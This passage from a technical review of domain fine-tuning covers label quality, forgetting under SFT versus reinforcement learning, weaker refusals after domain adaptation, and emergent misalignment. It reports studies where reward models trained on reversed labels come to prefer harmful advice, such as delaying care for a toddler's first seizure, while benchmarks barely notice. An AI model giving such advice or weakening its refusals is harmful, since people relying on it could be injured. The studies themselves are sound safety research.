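| The same, with a description of the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
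| Full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Each method used a different set of pairs, and reward models trained on those sets beforehand had differed by up to 0.6 points. The first gain could therefore be due to chance, but the last is much too large. A clinician judging an unfamiliar drug interaction from memory will probably also give worse labels than one who can look it up. Annotators were not allowed to leave the whole decision to an AI model.

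Rejected labels can still be useful. When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels of pairs that had failed their checks and added the pairs to the training data, the reward model's average score rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Many of the original labels must have been systematically wrong, because reversing random labels would not have raised the score.

A team with a fixed budget may get more information by labelling more pairs once than by having several experts label each pair. Suppose each expert independently makes a careless error 20% of the time. A majority of three will be wrong 10.4% of the time, so tripling the cost only roughly halves the error rate. When two answers are closely matched, a label with error rate ε carries about (1 − 2ε)² as much statistical information as a perfect one. By this measure, 3,000 pairs with one label each provide as much information as 1,080 perfect labels,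 while 1,000 pairs with three labels each, reduced to a majority vote, provide only as much as 627.

This calculation favours more pairs only if the errors are random. A bias shared by all the labels may explain why the 12 million unchecked pairs helped so little. A team could therefore have one expert label most pairs, with access to guidelines and patient details. Two more experts could independently label a random sample so the team can find out how often experts disagree and why.

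## Effects outside the training domain

Even with reliable labels, training a model for one field can change how it behaves in others. The model may lose general skills such as arithmetic, or refuse fewer harmful requests. If the training data favours harmful answers in one field, the model may also start to favour them elsewhere. Each side effect needs its own test, because a model can have one without the others.

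### Loss of general skills

Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 19,704 medical questions with expert answers. Ordinary SFT raised the model's accuracy on new medical questions from 35% to 45%, but also caused what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Its average on five general tests fell from about 60% to 35%, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 92% to 36%.

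Online reinforcement learning seems to cause less loss of general skills than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with SFT and with GRPO on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use. They tried dozens of settings to compare models that did equally well on the new task. The GRPO models kept nearly all their general skills, while the SFT models got worse at old tasks as they improved on the new one. The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, so a penalty cannot explain the difference.

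Their explanation is that a task usually has many correct answers, and reinforcement learning favours those the model already tends to give. Suppose a model answers correctly in its own wording 60% of the time, answers correctly in a textbook's wording 10% of the time, and is wrong 30% of the time. Rewarding correctness removes the wrong answers but gives no reason to change the ratio of the two wordings, so the model ends up using its own 86% of the time. SFT on the textbook's answers moves the model towards using the textbook's wording 100% of the time. Both models are then always right, but the KL divergence from the starting model is 0.36 after reinforcement learning and 2.30 after SFT.

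In one set of language model experiments, the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small experiment with images of digits, SFT on the set of correct labels calculated to require the smallest change to the model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the choice of training answers seems to matter more than the algorithm.

### What newer tests find

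*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in larger models. They ran SFT on correct answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter model, and GRPO with a checkable reward. Each table cell gives the gain on the training task followed by the average loss on other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

| Training task | Llama 3.1 8B: SFT | Llama 3.1 8B: GRPO | Qwen 2.5 7B: SFT | Qwen 2.5 7B: GRPO |
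|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference in most runs. The benefit seems to come from training on the model's own new answers. SFT also caused little or no forgetting when it used new answers that the model generated at the start of each pass. Using answers generated only once, by the starting model, did not prevent forgetting.

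The role of KL divergence is less certain. Its correlation with forgetting was only 0.52 across Chen and colleagues' experiments. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skills than an SFT model, even though its KL divergence from the original was larger. But they measured the divergence on general tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new one. Their reinforcement learning run also started from the SFT model, so it tested the effect of adding reinforcement learning to SFT. KL divergence is a useful warning sign of forgetting, but it cannot replace tests of general skills.

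### Reducing forgetting in SFT

Some of the forgetting attributed to SFT may come from poorly chosen training settings. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) points out that several studies used a fixed training recipe or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone. It cites evidence that a smaller learning rate can protect general skills without hurting performance on the new task. Chen and colleagues, however, found that a smaller rate reduced forgetting but kept the model from reaching its best score on the new task. The objection applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared many settings for both methods.

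The source of the example answers also matters. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model on answers from a Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more. On one difficult science test outside the training domain, the smaller Qwen model trained with SFT even scored higher than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

Differences in style alone may cause forgetting. Liang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics*, studied a simple mathematical model in which "4" and "four" are both correct answers to 2 + 2, but the teacher prefers one of them. They proved that, under certain conditions, fitting this preference makes the model give wrong answers on a task it had mastered, while reinforcement learning that rewards either form causes no errors. Real language models are far more complicated, so the proof shows only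 that this can happen.

Karan and colleagues tried to remove such differences by rewriting the expert answers before SFT. In the simplest form, the model is given an expert answer and writes its own version. Their full method then repeatedly regenerates the text from random points, and tends to keep versions to which the original model assigns higher probability. They also tested self-distillation, in which the model writes new answers during training and learns from a copy of itself that is given the expert answer.

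| Training | New medical questions | Average of general tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 60% |
| SFT on the expert answers | 45% | 35% |
| SFT on answers rewritten once | 46% | 51% |
| SFT with the full method | 46% | 52% |
| Self-distillation | 47% | 50% |

Rewriting the answers once prevented about two-thirds of the loss, and in medicine the full method added almost nothing to that. A single rewrite is therefore an attractive first step for a small team, if experts check a sample for new errors. The medical experiment did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which approach preserves more.

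### Does DPO forget less than SFT?

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training with SimPO on fixed answers from other sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. They did not test DPO, and because SimPO lacks DPO's reference model, this result may be weak evidence about DPO.

More direct evidence favours DPO. *CapTrack* (2026) found that DPO preserved existing abilities better than SFT during domain adaptation. The comparison held the amount of training equal, not the improvement in the domain, so DPO may have forgotten less partly because it learned less. *Thomson* (2026) skipped a separate SFT stage because SFT quickly damaged general skills, even with general data mixed in, and found DPO much more robust.

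In *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026), continued pretraining followed by a variant of DPO lowered the average on six general tests by 7.1 points. Continued pretraining caused 6.3 points of the drop and the DPO stage only 0.8, probably partly because half of the training data consisted of general preference pairs. A team that measures general skills only at the end could blame the wrong stage. A short DPO run seems fairly safe for general skills, but the collapse in the infertility study shows that a long one can damage even the skill it is meant to teach.

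### Weaker refusals

A model can keep its general knowledge and still become more likely to help with harmful requests. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) adapted three models with 1 to 2.6 billion parameters to healthcare, law and finance in 216 runs. It tested the model from each run on 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model favours true answers over common falsehoods. The table shows the results of ordinary SFT, averaged over three runs.

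| Model and measure | Before | Healthcare | Law | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B, harmful requests not refused | 1.5% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 4.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful requests not refused | 8.5% | 13.3% | 10.2% | 11.2% |
| Gemma-2 2B, TruthfulQA | 53.1% | 46.2% | 52.3% | 47.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, TruthfulQA | 43.4% | 40.8% | 45.6% | 45.6% |

Two of the three models refused less often after training in every field, though most changes were small. After training on law and finance, Llama scored higher on the truthfulness test but refused slightly less often, so improvement on one measure does not guarantee improvement on the other. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the requests even before training. Deliberately adding misleading statements to the training data had no consistent effect.

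Paramkusham then tried three ways to restore refusals. One was a round of DPO on 5,000 general preference pairs, which changed the refusal rate by about 0.1 percentage points. But the DPO loss stayed near 0.693, its value when the policy does not distinguish preferred from rejected answers, and the policy ranked only 51.5% of the pairs correctly. The policy had learned almost nothing, so the experiment does not show that DPO cannot restore refusals. The learning rate was low, and the pairs came from a whole dialogue dataset rather than its harmlessness subset.

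Another attempt mixed preferred answers from the same dataset into SFT, but this raised the share of harmful requests not refused by an average of 9.6 percentage points across Gemma and Llama. Most of these "safety" examples were ordinary helpful answers, so they may have taught the models to comply. Results also varied widely between runs with the same settings. In three runs on finance, Gemma failed to refuse 2%, 15% and 69.5% of the requests.

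The last attempt was to train a separate set of parameter changes on such answers and add them to the domain model at half strength. Refusals stayed about the same, but Gemma lost another 3.8 points on TruthfulQA. None of the three attempts repaired the damage. Examples of actual refusals would be a more sensible starting point.

The first version of the study overstated how often Llama failed to refuse harmful requests after legal training, reporting 70% instead of 10.2%. The scoring program searched for phrases such as "I can't" but missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe. The corrected figure still counts any answer without a refusal phrase as a failure, even a useless one, so it does not measure how much harmful help the models gave.

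### Harmful tendencies that spread

Harmless training data can weaken a model's refusals. Emergent misalignment, by contrast, occurs when training on harmful behaviour in one narrow area leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first showed this in 2025, when they fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and the models became misaligned in areas unrelated to coding.

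Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, tested whether the same thing happens to reward models. They took two of Liu and colleagues' Skywork reward models, one based on Llama-3.1-8B and the other on Qwen3-8B. An AI model wrote 1,000 medical questions, each with a sound answer and a harmful one of similar length, and a separate set of 1,000 financial questions. Puri and Prakash then labelled the harmful answer as preferred in every pair.

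In one pair, a parent describes a two-year-old whose first seizure happened during a fever. Both answers suggest it was a febrile seizure, but the sound one says the child must see a medical professional that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to the emergency department.

The researchers trained each reward model on one dataset, then trained the underlying language models on the same data with DPO and with SFT, which used only the harmful answers. A different AI model wrote 799 test pairs covering eight fields, including law and home safety. The table shows how often each model favoured the harmful answer.

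| Base model and training data | Language model before | After SFT | After DPO | Reward model before | Reward model after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, medical | 24.8% | 54.2% | 66.8% | 0% | 87.6% |
| Llama, financial | 24.8% | 56.1% | 71.2% | 0% | 97.6% |
| Qwen, medical | 22.5% | 46.3% | 30.0% | 0% | 91.5% |
| Qwen, financial | 22.5% | 47.4% | 30.9% | 0% | 95.7% |

(One of the paper's tables gives 95.5% for the Llama reward model trained on financial pairs, but its figures for the eight fields average 97.6%.)

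The reversal appeared in all seven fields outside each training set. After medical training, the Llama reward model preferred harmful advice in 55% of pairs about relationships and in every pair about home safety. The effect was weaker on eight open-ended questions that Betley and colleagues used, where the reward models preferred the harmful answer in 17% to 51% of pairs. The models had apparently learned a preference for a certain kind of bad advice more than for harm in general.

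Puri and Prakash conclude that reward models are more vulnerable than language models. The gap is large, but they measured the two kinds of model differently. They measured reward models by their scores, which training changes directly. For language models, they compared the average log-probability per token of the two answers, whereas DPO trains the change in log-probability from the reference model. DPO could therefore have made the implicit reward favour the harmful answer in many pairs without making that answer more probable than the sound one.

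When the models wrote their own answers to the open-ended questions, an AI grader judged 1.2% to 8% of the SFT models' answers misaligned, but none of 800 answers from the DPO models. Yet in comparisons between two given texts, Llama had favoured harmful answers more often after DPO than after SFT, so such preferences do not reliably predict what a model will write.

### The harmless control and the benchmark

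To test whether narrow training would damage the reward models regardless of the labels, Puri and Prakash trained them on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the politer one was labelled as better. The Llama reward model then scored harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs and the Qwen model in 7.3%, so most of the reversal came from the harmful labels.

The control still changed the scores a great deal. A reward model computes its score from an internal vector at the end of the answer, and the score depends largely on the vector's direction. Average scores for the Llama reward model, calculated from the vectors' reported lengths and directions, show the change.

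| Training | Sound advice | Harmful advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1 | −7.0 |
| Politeness (control) | 0.1 | −2.9 |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.0 | 2.6 |
| Harmful financial advice | −0.8 | 2.8 |

All three kinds of training made the vectors for sound and harmful advice point in nearly the same direction, which shrank the gap between their scores. Harmful advice came to score higher only when the labels favoured harm, after a further turn of a few degrees. After 10 of the 63 updates, the gap had already shrunk, but the models still preferred sound advice more than 90% of the time.

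Shrinking a pair's reward gap from 37 to 3 has the same effect on that pair as making β about 12 times larger, so even a team with good intentions should choose β again after fine-tuning a reward model.

Scores on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark, gave little indication that a reward model had come to prefer harmful advice about nine times in ten. The Llama reward model's overall score fell from 83.8 to 78.5 after harmful medical training and to 79.0 after financial training, but both scores were still above the unmodified Qwen model's 77.9. Scores in the safety category fell further, by 6.6 to 12.2 points across the two models.

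Puri and Prakash deliberately reversed every label, so their results are more relevant to sabotage, or to a team that downloads a reward model of unknown origin, than to ordinary labelling errors. The study does not show what such errors do, since random mistakes usually leave most labels favouring the better answer. A useful follow-up would reverse 5%, 10% or 25% of the labels to find where the preference for harm begins to spread. Almost every result comes from a single training run, and the researchers did not train a policy with the corrupted reward models.

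### Reinforcement learning with an AI grader

According to Puri and Prakash, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found that open-weight language models became more misaligned when trained using GRPO with an AI grader than when trained using SFT on the same number of samples. This makes it more plausible that a bad reward would corrupt a policy. The models first needed a short round of SFT, presumably because the grader can't reward misaligned answers if the policy never writes any. Even rewards that seemed harmless could cause misalignment.

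This makes the research on forgetting less reassuring. Reinforcement learning may preserve a model's mathematical ability and general knowledge while spreading a bad tendency more strongly than SFT would. A high score on general tests is therefore not evidence that a policy has avoided emergent misalignment.

### Checks outside the domain

These results justify running the same general tests before training and after each stage, and examining each score separately. The tests should include ordinary conversation, because testing only the trained skill can miss losses there. When Chen and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B arithmetic puzzles, its win rate on general requests fell from 41.6% to zero.

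To check for changes in refusals, a team should send the same harmful requests to the model before and after training, and read a sample of the answers to catch scoring mistakes such as the missed apostrophes. Because refusal rates can vary so much between runs, the team must test the exact version it plans to release.

The team should test the reward model on pairs of sound and harmful answers from several fields outside its training domain. Puri and Prakash used about 100 pairs per field, which is easily enough to expose a reversal like theirs. The team should check the size of the score gaps as well as the rankings.

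Testing also needs to include open-ended questions unrelated to the policy's field, with people reading the answers that an AI grader flags. If 1.2% of answers are misaligned, the lowest rate among the SFT models, a sample of 100 has a 30% chance of containing none. A sample of about 250 would have a 95% chance of containing at least one.
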